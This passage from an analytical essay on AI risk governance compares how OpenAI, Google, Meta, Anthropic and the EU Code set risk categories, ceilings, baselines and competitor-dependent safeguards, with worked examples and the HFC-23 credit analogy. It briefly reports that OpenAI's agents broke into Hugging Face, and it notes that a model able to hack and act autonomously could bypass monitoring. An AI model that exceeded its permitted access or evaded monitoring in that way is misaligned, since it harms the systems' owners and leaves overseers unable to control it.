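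Only some deployment changes lead to a new check. OpenAI reassesses an existing model if a significant change in its conditions of use, such as the release of its weights, means that earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. Google looks for new capabilities or material improvements that could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. Meta updates its published report if, for instance, a model moves from closed to open release. Keeping agent logs for 30 days would probably trigger none of these, since it adds no dangerous capability. Meta lists logging among its safeguards against cyber misuse. Under all three frameworks, the logs would count only as a reduction in risk. Google writes that it should assess a mitigation and its effects "holistically", which leaves room for side effects such as the exposed records, but it describes no procedure for weighing them.

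One of these ceilings became relevant in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, which applied regardless of how safe the model was in biology. OpenAI had also recently learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Many tasks involving Astra stayed paused longer, until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems.

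Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Some Astra training and testing continued under the new security requirements, and OpenAI announced that it would develop the framework further. Even with a written limit, a company evidently still decides what counts as halting development.

### How the choice of categories changes the verdict

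Suppose, with invented figures, that a change to a model's safeguards has these effects:

| Expected deaths a year | Before | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | 10 | 4 | −6 |
| Biological misuse | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| All misuse | 11 | 7 | −4 |

Suppose two companies have the same model, safeguards and expected victims, but define their risk categories differently. One has a single category called "misuse", where expected deaths fall from 11 to 7, so the change dominates. The other separates cyber from biological misuse and finds that biological risk has tripled. The change is a violation if that company forbids any increase in a category or sets a ceiling of 2 biological deaths a year.

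Merging categories can turn an undecided case into an improvement, as it does here, but it can't turn an improvement into a worsening, because if no category's risk rises and at least one falls, the total falls too. Someone who wants a change approved therefore has a reason to favour broad categories, and an opponent has a reason to keep dividing them until one shows an increase in risk. For example, the opponent could divide biological misuse further, into attacks by novices and attacks by experts. Any safeguard that hindered one group while slightly helping the other would then fail to dominate.

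A company that merges the categories also weighs their harms against each other without having to defend the weights. Adding 4 and 3 to get 7 treats a death from a cyber attack as equal to a death from a biological one. Many people would accept that, but they might object if the biological deaths came in rare epidemics and the cyber deaths a few at a time.

Companies define risk categories differently and revise them over time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* used to have a category called "Model Autonomy". Version 2 made self-improvement a category with thresholds and moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication to a list of research subjects, along with nuclear and radiological capabilities. It dropped persuasion because OpenAI judged that it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. Yet OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and loss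 of control, as well as for cyber offence and CBRN. OpenAI (2026) published that framework in May to show how its practices fit the EU Code and California law, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. An update that made a model more manipulative but less useful to hackers would be an improvement under the *Preparedness Framework* and a mixed change under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

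A harm is a good candidate for a separate category when it follows its own causal path and calls for its own safeguards. OpenAI separated self-improvement because it considered the danger distinct and measured it with different tests, and that reason doesn't depend on the results. Convenience after the results are known is not a good reason to divide a category. A company can guard against such divisions by fixing the categories before testing and, whenever it changes them, publishing the result under both the old and the new categories. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification, and they note that outsiders need a change log to distinguish such weakening from legitimate adaptation.

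Meta's rule depends less on how risks are categorized. If any one threat scenario can make a model high-risk, it doesn't matter whether that scenario is listed under "cyber" or "misuse". But dividing risks into scenarios can cause the same problem as dividing them into categories, because two scenarios might each fall just short of a "substantial" contribution but exceed it together.

When risk limits are set by category, no limit applies to a harm that falls outside every category. Among other conditions, OpenAI and Meta include a risk only if its harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be remedied, and Meta leaves harms that unfold gradually to its other safety processes. Stelling and colleagues scored most of the companies they assessed close to zero on looking for risks that nobody had yet identified.

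### The case for separate ceilings, and its cost

Setting a separate limit for each risk category prevents hidden trades between categories. If a company judged only its total risk, it could offset an increase in biological risk with a reduction in cyber risk, and people outside the company might never find out. With separate limits, the company would have to raise the biological limit openly before exceeding it. One person can also be responsible for each limit, and an auditor can check it without sharing the company's views on how different harms compare. Checkable limits are more valuable under California's SB-53, which Stelling and colleagues report provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

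Ceilings also protect against mistaken estimates of a benefit. In the invented case, the total improves only if cyber deaths fall by more than two. If they fall by one instead of the estimated six, total deaths rise from 11 to 12. A company with a biological ceiling of 2 would have rejected the change whatever its cyber team estimated.

That protection can lead to more deaths when the estimates are right. With ceilings of 10 cyber deaths and 2 biological deaths a year, a company may run a service that causes 12 deaths but not one that causes 7, if 3 of the 7 are biological. If the cyber ceiling were 1,000, the rule would forbid a safeguard that cut cyber deaths from 1,000 to 100 while raising biological deaths from 1.9 to 2.1. Nearly 900 more people would then die each year than with the safeguard. In effect, the rule ignores any increase that stays within a ceiling and forbids any that exceeds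 it, however many deaths the change would prevent in another category. A rule on the total, such as the French railways' principle that a new system be "globally at least equivalent" in safety, would allow the safeguard.

Defenders of ceilings can answer that the company should look for a better option before it accepts the exchange. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that reviews safeguards, may recommend different deployment conditions or stronger protection when it finds a plan inadequate. The company might be able to keep the cyber safeguard and restrict biological questions separately, unless the same feature produces both effects, in which case it still has to choose between them.

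A second difficulty is that the categories affect one another. OpenAI warns that a model capable of both hacking and long independent action could bypass the monitoring the company relies on to detect every other risk. Google calls machine-learning research a "cross-cutting" risk factor because a model that speeds up AI development can worsen both misuse and misalignment. A modest increase in cyber risk could therefore push another category over its limit, even if cyber risk stays within its own. Checking each limit separately is reliable only if each category's estimate includes the effects of changes in the others.

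The companies also allow exceptions to their ceilings. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in a category if another developer has released a comparably dangerous system with weaker protection, as long as doing so does not "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. Google may accept weaker security for a model's weights if it judges that the benefits of releasing them openly outweigh the risks. Either exception may be sensible in a particular case, but using one requires an overall judgement of the kind that separate ceilings were supposed to avoid, and neither company has published a method for making it.

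## The baseline: what the new risk is compared with

A company and its regulator can agree on how risky a system will be after a change but disagree about whether risk has gone up, because they use different baselines. Four baselines matter most for AI deployments: the system as deployed just before the change, the system as first approved, a world without the deployment, and a world in which competitors deploy their own systems anyway.

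### One change, four answers

Suppose online fraud costs its victims $100 million a year. A company releases an AI agent that both honest customers and fraudsters find useful. Losses rise to $110 million, a level the regulator accepts. The company later gives the agent more tools, and losses reach $130 million. It now proposes a filter that would cut them to $120 million. If it withdrew the agent instead, its users would move to a rival's agent with weaker filters, and losses would be $125 million.

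| Baseline | Fraud losses a year | Difference once the filter is in place |
|---|---|---|
| The system as deployed yesterday | $130 million | −$10 million |
| The system as first approved | $110 million | +$10 million |
| A world without the deployment | $100 million | +$20 million |
| Competitors deploy anyway | $125 million | −$5 million |

The filter improves on two of the baselines and is worse than the other two, although nobody disputes the figures. The comparison with yesterday is the right one for deciding whether to install the filter. The comparison with the approved system shows that the agent now does more harm than the regulator accepted, with or without the filter. The other two comparisons concern whether the company should offer the agent at all, and they differ only in their assumptions about the company's rivals.

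The choice of baseline doesn't affect which of two options is safer, because the same baseline is subtracted from both. Compared with a world without the deployment, the agent adds $30 million in losses without the filter and $20 million with it, so the filter still reduces losses by $10 million. The baseline matters when a rule permits or credits a change based on whether risk is above or below that baseline. A rule that compares each update with the previous version also resets the baseline every time, so a long series of small increases can pass.

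### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a deployment adds to what would exist without it:

marginal risk = risk with the deployment − risk without the deployment

In the fraud example, the net risk is $20 million if nobody else offers a comparable agent and −$5 million if a rival would take over the users. The formula is the same in both cases, but what would happen without the deployment is different.

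The term "marginal risk" became prominent in AI policy in 2024, during a dispute over whether governments should restrict the open release of model weights. Some researchers had shown that open models would give dangerous answers, for example about pathogens. Critics replied that this proved little unless the answers were more useful than those already available from a search engine or a closed model. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed this reply in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They proposed that anyone assessing a threat should first establish the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence that open models add to the risk. They concluded that research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

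The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration adopted marginal risk as its standard in a report that July. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government monitor the risks instead. This lack of evidence doesn't show that the marginal risk is small, and nobody can recall weights that people download while the government waits for better evidence. The released model then becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

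### The EU's comparison with an earlier model

The EU's Code of Practice contains the most detailed comparative test among current AI rules. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, covers large-scale risks and lets a provider treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a "safe reference model". The provider applies the test to one systemic risk at a time, so a model may qualify for cyber offence but fail for harmful manipulation.

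A model must meet three conditions to serve as the reference. First, it must either have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter in July 2025, or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result that was reported to the EU's AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's design, behaviour and safeguards, and the Code assumes that providers know this about their own models. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

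The new model must then meet three conditions of its own:

- The provider foresees no "materially different systemic risk scenario" compared with the reference model.
- The new model's scores on light benchmarks, for both general capabilities and those relevant to the risk, are all "lower than or equal to (within a negligible margin of error)" the reference model's. The provider may disregard minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
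- No known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could "be reasonably foreseen to result in a material increase in the systemic risk", and no other reasonable grounds suggest such an increase.

The provider must leave a safety margin for measurement errors and gaps in its knowledge of the reference model. A model that passes earns the following exemptions:

| Ordinary duty | Exemption |
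|---|---|
| Have independent outsiders evaluate the model for each systemic risk | Not required for a risk on which the model qualifies |
| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for a risk on which the model qualifies |
| Update the report to the AI Office at least every six months, if the model is among the provider's most capable | Not required if the model qualifies on every risk the provider has identified |
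| Publish a summary of the model's report where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Not required for a qualifying model |
| Publish a summary of the safety framework under the same condition | Not required if all the provider's models qualify |

The provider must still identify and analyse the risks, decide whether they are acceptable, and explain in its report why the model passes. If the reference model later loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to carry out everything it had skipped.

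This test is stricter than a comparison of totals, because a large fall in cyber risk cannot make up for a material rise in manipulation risk. It is looser than dominance, since it requires no improvement and tolerates small increases. Its weakest point is the reference model. A model released before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, and a provider with several eligible models can choose the one that makes the new model look best. The benchmark condition limits this choice, because the reference model must be at least as capable as the new one. At the recent pace of progress, few new flagship models will pass, so the test is more useful for smaller models and minor revisions.

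A separate provision uses other companies' models as the baseline. The European Commission exempts a model from the Code's security commitment, which covers theft and unauthorised access, if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one. That holds for capabilities, but a stolen model could still contain private training data. The exemption also covers more models each time a more capable open model is released.

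The working-group chairs who led the drafting recommended regular reviews of the chapter, for instance every two years.

### What developers promise about their competitors

The EU's main test compares a model with an approved predecessor. OpenAI and Anthropic have written provisions that depend on what rivals do.

Section 4.3 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, "Marginal risk", makes an exception for cases where a rival has a less protected system. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that such a case has occurred, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It must judge that overall risk would not meaningfully increase and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information that supports this claim.

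When OpenAI introduced the clause, Fortune (2025) reported criticism centred on a sentence saying that OpenAI "may adjust our requirements" after a rival's high-risk release. The conditions immediately after that sentence in OpenAI's announcement bar it from relaxing its requirements because of a rumour about a rival, relaxing them in secret or dropping to the rival's level. But the clause sets no fixed minimum for safeguards, so if a rival had almost none, OpenAI could keep only slightly more, subject to its own judgement about overall risk.

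OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers competitors whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. One factor is the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds and any public evidence of their safeguards. Unlike section 4.3, this review doesn't require public acknowledgement.

The clause may not last in its present form. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 announcement when it classed Astra as Critical. A later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes new safety cases and stronger evidence requirements.

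Anthropic has moved further towards a competitor baseline. Its original policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, replaced this with commitments that depend on rivals. They apply to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

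If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has "strong evidence" that *all* competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary. If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

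These commitments don't oblige Anthropic to delay in the hardest case, when it has no significant lead and even one relevant competitor is careless. Anthropic may then rely on a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risks other systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise, the report needs approval only from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. When risk across the industry is high, Anthropic must also use the report to compare competitors' capabilities and safeguards with its own and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model's marginal contribution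 is small.

An advocate of the change points out in the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that earlier versions always allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The old promise was therefore weaker than many people thought. Still, Anthropic would have had to revise it openly before proceeding, which the new policy doesn't require.

Anthropic has since updated the policy several times. In its log of updates, it described the two changes in version 3.1 as minor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, keeps the appendix of commitments related to competitors and the reasoning behind it. It also changes the threshold meant to define a highly capable model. A model now reaches that threshold if Anthropic's models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at competitive cost,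 or if AI progress doubles in pace for reasons that probably include the automation of research. Redefining the term can change when the commitments apply, even if their wording stays the same.

### How total risk can rise while marginal risks stay small

One objection to a competitor baseline is that every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk while their combined decisions make the world much more dangerous. A simple game with invented figures shows how this can happen.

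Developers A and B share a market worth $24 billion a year. If both keep strict safeguards, or both relax them, each takes half. If only one relaxes, it releases sooner and takes $20 billion, leaving $4 billion for the other. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both are strict, 9% if one relaxes and 10% if both do. Most of the increase comes from the first relaxed system, because an attacker needs only one. Each percentage point of risk costs each developer an expected $1 billion.

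| | B strict | B relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| A strict | A earns 10, B earns 10; risk 2% | A earns −5, B earns 11; risk 9% |
| A relaxed | A earns 11, B earns −5; risk 9% | A earns 2, B earns 2; risk 10% |

All earnings here are after expected losses. If B stays strict, A earns $11 billion by relaxing and $10 billion by staying strict. If B relaxes, A earns $2 billion by relaxing and loses $5 billion by staying strict. A earns more by relaxing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both relax and each earns $2 billion, although each would have earned $10 billion if both had stayed strict.

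Now suppose each developer assesses its marginal risk assuming the other will relax anyway. Each compares 9% with 10% and reports that it adds one percentage point. Both calculations are correct given what the other developer does, but total risk has risen by eight points, from 2% to 10%. The reported contributions add up to two points, leaving six unaccounted for.

OpenAI's clause partly prevents this. It doesn't let a developer relax merely because it expects a rival to do so, so if both A and B adopted the clause, neither could go first. But once a less careful developer has gone first, whether A meets the condition that "overall risk" must not meaningfully increase depends on the date of the baseline. A's relaxation completes a rise from 2% to 10% if risk is measured from before the rival's release, but adds one percentage point if it is measured from the day after. OpenAI might or might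 not consider that one-point increase meaningful.

Anthropic replies that unilateral restraint may not lower total risk. If one developer pauses while others continue, it writes, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer loses its ability to do safety research. In the game, once B has relaxed, A's strictness lowers the risk only from 10% to 9% and costs A $7 billion. If A would have spent some of that money on research that cuts the risk by two points, relaxing would have brought the risk down to 8%, compared with 9% under restraint.

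The reply is sound if B's choice is fixed and A's research is as valuable as A believes. Both assumptions favour A's commercial interest, and A is the one judging them. B's choice may also depend on A's. If A can credibly promise to be strict when B is strict and relaxed when B is relaxed, B earns 10 by being strict and 2 by being relaxed, so strict safeguards become the better choice for B as well. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors works somewhat like this, and Anthropic says it hopes such commitments will help avoid a race to the bottom.

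The promise works only if developers can check on each other, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies. It requires strong evidence about all relevant competitors before it promises to match them, so a single secretive competitor could release it from the commitment. Anthropic could reverse the burden of proof by making the promise hold unless it had strong evidence that a competitor was careless. That version would hurt Anthropic more if the competitor turned out to be careless.

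In February and July 2026, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses and careless ones race ahead, had not yet arisen. OpenAI says it has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Developers evidently hold back on their own sometimes, but this doesn't show whether total risk fell as a result.

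### Inflated baselines

The developers in the game take the baseline as they find it. A company can also push the baseline up. If a rule gives credit for reductions, then

credit = baseline risk − risk after the change,

and the company can earn more credit either by making the system safer or by making the baseline worse.

The best-documented case comes from climate policy. Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, as waste. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits by destroying the gas, and buyers in richer countries used the credits to cover their own emissions. The mechanism counted one tonne of HFC-23 as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so destroying one tonne earned 11,700 credits. The legal scholar Michael Wara estimated in *Nature* in 2007 that the credits would cost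 buyers €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

A hypothetical factory makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year. If it runs efficiently, its HFC-23 waste is 1.5% of output, or 150 tonnes, and destroying it earns 1,755,000 credits. If the factory lets the waste rise to 3%, it destroys 300 tonnes and earns 3,510,000 credits. It releases no HFC-23 in either case. The extra 1,755,000 credits represent no reduction compared with running efficiently, but their buyers may emit 1,755,000 more tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the trade raises total emissions.

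The mechanism's administrators foresaw part of the problem. They limited credits to factories with an operating history, capped the output that could earn credits, and capped the creditable waste rate at 3%. But a factory that would otherwise have had a lower rate still had no reason to reduce its waste. Lambert Schneider (2011) found that some factories produced less HFC-23 during periods when they could not earn credits for it. Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) then studied projects in Russia under a related scheme, covering HFC-23 and another industrial gas. Every project increased its waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more of it. Technical faults are unlikely to explain why waste rose at every project just as it became profitable. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its emissions trading system in 2013.

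An AI developer could inflate a baseline in the same way. Suppose expected fraud losses from its agent are $40 million a year. The developer adds a payment tool without any checks, and expected losses rise to $60 million. A month later it adds the checks it had already planned, and expected losses fall to $45 million. The developer could then report a $15 million reduction in risk by using the month before the checks as its baseline, even though expected losses are $5 million higher than before it added the tool.

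A developer can inflate the baseline without making any real system worse. Developers often test a version of a model with its refusals removed to find out what the model can do. The difference between that version and the released one shows what the safeguards achieve, but it would be a poor measure of credit because the developer probably never meant to release the unprotected version. A competitor baseline is even easier to inflate, since the developer only has to predict a more reckless rival. In the game, A's relaxation adds seven points of risk if B stays strict and one point if B relaxes, so A can remove six points from its own account by forecasting that B will relax.

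The AI provisions above don't pay developers for reducing risk, so they lack the direct incentive that HFC-23 credits created. But they offer lighter duties or permission to proceed, which can be very valuable to a company racing to release a model. The simplest protection is to fix the baseline at a date before anyone could profit from raising it, and to count a safeguard as part of the baseline from the day the developer plans it.

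## Exchange rates between kinds of harm

Even with a fixed baseline, the effects of the 30-day agent logs are measured in three different units. Expected cyber losses fall by $15 million a year, 50,000 more records are exposed, and the yearly probability of a mass-casualty event falls by about one in a million. Adding these up requires exchange rates, which health economists and railway engineers have set for decades. AI researchers have begun to estimate some risks in dollars, but mostly within a single category.

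### Money, deaths and years of healthy life

The simplest common unit is a death, but counting deaths leaves out people who survive with an injury or illness. Health-adjusted life years include them. One version, the quality-adjusted life year, multiplies each year lived by a score between 0 (as bad as being dead) and 1 (full health). Another, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), measures losses by multiplying the years people live with a condition by a weight for its severity, then adding the years they lose by dying early.

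Suppose a company hires 100 people to read conversations about violent plots, and each of them suffers for two years from a condition with a severity weight of 0.2. Together they lose 100 × 2 × 0.2 = 40 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), as much as one person who dies 40 years early. To outweigh this harm, the scheme has to save more than eight people who would each have lived another five healthy years, or one who would have lived another 50. Counting deaths instead would give each life equal weight, so the choice of unit involves a judgement about whose loss matters more.

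Neither unit measures the harm from stolen money or leaked data unless somebody's health suffers. Money can measure all three entries for the logs, but then deaths need a price. Economists usually derive one from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay £16 to cut their risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay £1.6 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this figure the value of preventing a fatality, and it doesn't represent what a person would accept in exchange for certain death.

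### Injuries on British railways

British railway companies convert injuries into deaths, and then deaths into money. They measure harm in fatalities and weighted injuries (FWI). The current weights appear in a glossary by the industry's safety body, RSSB's *GB mainline railway*:

| Harm | Who it applies to | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year of the accident | Anyone | 1 |
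| "Specified" injury, such as a broken leg or an amputation | Staff on duty | 8 |
| Injury that sends the person from the scene to hospital | Passengers, the public, off-duty staff | 40 |
| Other injury, or shock, that keeps someone from normal duties for over seven days | Staff | 100 |
| Any other injury or shock | Anyone | 1,000 |

A year with 2 deaths, 16 specified injuries and 80 passengers taken to hospital would score 2 + 16/8 + 80/40 = 6 FWI.

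Each weight is an average over injuries of differing severity. A guard who breaks a leg on duty counts as an eighth of a death, while a passenger who breaks a leg in the same accident and goes to hospital counts as a fortieth. The same weight applies to everyone in the passenger's category, including people with bruises who go home the same evening.

RSSB changed its injury categories and weights in January 2021, mainly to match the current legal rules for reporting injuries, according to *Evaluating Safety through Fatalities Weighted Injuries* (2021). The old system counted an injury that kept a passenger in hospital for more than 24 hours as a tenth of a death, and a lesser injury that still required a trip to hospital as one two-hundredth. Suppose a station redesign prevents 4 injuries that would have needed two nights in hospital and causes 40 that need only a few hours there. Under the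 old weights, these invented figures give 0.4 weighted deaths prevented and 0.2 caused, a net reduction of 0.2.

| | Old weights | Current weights |
|---|---|---|
| 4 long stays prevented | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| 40 short visits added | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| Net change in FWI | −0.2 | +0.9 |

The redesign reduces harm under the old weights and increases it under the current ones. This case is extreme because the redesign trades one kind of hospital injury for the other, and the current system no longer distinguishes between them. The averages may still work well for the network as a whole. The EU railway agency's *Fatalities and weighted serious injuries (FWSIs)* uses a simpler rate and counts every serious injury as 0.1 deaths.

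The conversion into money comes from a legal duty. A British court ruled in 1949 that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. According to Jack's *Railway industry guidance on managing risks*, companies compare the two by multiplying FWI by the value of preventing a fatality, then about £1.6 million. A measure that prevents half an FWI a year is therefore worth £800,000 a year. If it costs more, the company must judge whether the excess is "gross", allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. Railway companies still use this framework, according to Gilmartin's *Is there a balance between safety and costs?*, and RSSB updated its guidance on such calculations in 2025.

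### The additive formula and its conditions

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa worked out when a weighted sum is justified in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard text on choices with several aims. Their additive formula is

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + k₂u₂(x₂) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ).

Here xᵢ is the level of harm in category i. The function uᵢ turns that level into a score from 0 (the worst level considered) to 1 (the best). The weights kᵢ are positive and add up to 1, and u is the overall score. Higher scores are better, unlike in a risk total. The functions need not be straight lines, so the first thousand leaked records can count for more than the next thousand.

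The additive formula is valid for uncertain outcomes only if the decision-maker cares about the odds in each category separately and not about how the outcomes combine. Keeney and Raiffa call this condition additive independence. It can fail when, for example, hackers threaten a town's electricity and phones. In one gamble, the town has a 50% chance of losing both and a 50% chance of keeping both. In another, it loses exactly one, with equal odds for each. Each service has a 50% chance of failing in either gamble, so the formula gives both gambles the same score. Most residents would presumably prefer to lose exactly one, because in a blackout without phones nobody can call an ambulance.

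A weaker condition, mutual utility independence, allows for this. It requires that people's attitude to gambles in some categories doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. With two categories, the formula then becomes

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂)u₁u₂,

and the weights no longer have to add up to 1. If having just one service is worth 0.8, then k₁ = k₂ = 0.8 and the last term is −0.6u₁u₂. Keeping both scores 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 1. Losing exactly one scores 0.8, while the gamble between both and neither averages only 0.5. The result now agrees with the residents.

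Additive independence seems a fair approximation for the logs. A leaked record is probably about as bad in a year with high cyber losses as in a year with low ones, at least if the leak doesn't cause the losses.

### Why a weight needs a range

An analyst can find the weights by asking a decision-maker about "swings", which are moves from a category's worst level to its best. The decision-maker imagines every category at its worst level and chooses the swing she would most like to make. She gives that swing 100 points and scores the others relative to it. Dividing each score by the total gives the weights.

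Suppose a manager does this for two of the log entries. The cyber swing runs from $40 million in losses to $25 million, and the privacy swing from 60,000 exposed records to 10,000. She gives cyber 100 points and privacy 60, so the weights are 0.625 and 0.375. With straight-line scores, keeping the logs gets 0.625 and not keeping them gets 0.375. Her answers also imply that protecting 50,000 records is worth 60% of $15 million to her, which is $9 million, or $180 a record.

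In general, if Rᵢ is the distance between the worst and best levels in category i, each unit of harm carries a weight of

wᵢ = kᵢ / Rᵢ,

and the exchange rate between two harms is the ratio of these unit weights. For the manager, it is (0.375 / 50,000) ÷ (0.625 / 15,000,000) = 180 dollars a record.

Now suppose somebody adds an option that would expose 510,000 records, which makes the privacy swing ten times as large. If the manager still gives it 60 points, she values a record at only $18. To keep her price at $180, she has to give privacy 600 points for every 100 she gives cyber. So neither a statement such as "privacy counts for 37.5% of our decision" nor a committee's rating of privacy as 8 out of 10 for importance shows how much the company values privacy. In experiments, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber (1993) found that people adjust their weights too little when the range changes.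 An analyst can catch the mistake by converting the weights into a price per record and asking whether the decision-maker accepts it.

### The break-even price of an exposed record

An analyst can also leave the price open and calculate where the decision would change:

break-even price = (cyber savings + value of the fall in mass-casualty risk) / extra exposed records.

Counting only cyber losses, the logs break even at $300 of harm per exposed record ($15 million / 50,000), and are worth keeping if the harm is lower.

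Including the mass-casualty entry requires a value for the event. If it would kill a million people and each death counts as $10 million, the event counts as $10 trillion. Lowering its yearly probability by one in a million is then worth $10 million a year. The plausible range for that fall, from 0 to 20 in a million, has a large effect:

| Fall in yearly probability | Value of the fall | Break-even price per record |
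|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $300 |
| 1 in a million | $10 million | $500 |
| 20 in a million | $200 million | $4,300 |

The total depends most on its least certain entry. A manager who values a record at $180 should keep the logs wherever the probability lies in this range, and one who values it at $5,000 should not. Between $300 and $4,300, the decision depends on where the probability lies, which nobody can measure well. At $1,000 a record, for example, the logs are worth keeping only if they lower the probability by more than 3.5 in a million. A manager in that position needs better evidence on mass-casualty misuse, and more precise data on cyber losses would hardly help.

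The central estimate can also mislead, because summing expected harms requires the average fall in probability, which may be much higher than the most likely fall. If falls of 0, 1 and 20 in a million were equally likely, the average would be 7 in a million and the break-even price would be $1,700, over three times the central figure.

Reporting a break-even price makes one value judgement explicit, so readers can compare the price with their own view of what a leaked record is worth. But every figure above $300 also depends on valuing a death at $10 million. At $1 million a death, the range would run only from $300 to $700. The developer should therefore publish that assumption too, preferably with results for several values.

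The $10 trillion figure also assumes that a million deaths in one event are exactly a million times as bad as one death. Railway research gives this limited support. Jack reports a study which found that people placed no higher value on preventing an accident with many deaths than on preventing the same number of deaths one at a time. They also placed no higher value on preventing deaths in dreaded accidents, such as fires. But the Ladbroke Grove train crash, one of the worst he mentions, killed 31 people. A million deaths at once could also destroy the institutions that survivors rely on, and a study of train accidents can't show how much worse that would be.

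### Estimates of AI risk in dollars

The cyber entry for the logs is invented, but researchers have started to estimate such figures. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) began with one of them, the probability that a criminal group successfully develops and deploys malware. Security experts looked at the hardest hacking task a hypothetical AI model could solve, then estimated that probability for a group with access to the model.

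Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, extended this into a method with six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and attack.
2. Break each scenario down into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for attackers without useful AI, drawing on past incidents.
4. Choose measures of AI capability, such as scores on hacking tests.
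5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had AI with a given score.
6. Combine the estimates by simulation, drawing many random values from the experts' ranges.

The simulation gives a distribution of yearly losses, which supports statements of the form "there is an X% probability that losses exceed $Y". For cyber attacks, the basic calculation is

yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

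In a hypothetical example, 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success, causing $10 million of losses a year. If AI raises each of those four numbers by 20%, annual losses more than double, to $20.7 million. A company that tested only whether AI improves the success rate would miss most of that increase.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. The best AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them. Expected losses fell for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, but the decrease may not be real. The researchers attribute it partly to the simulated experts' estimates, which had narrower ranges than the baseline and so lowered the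 average.

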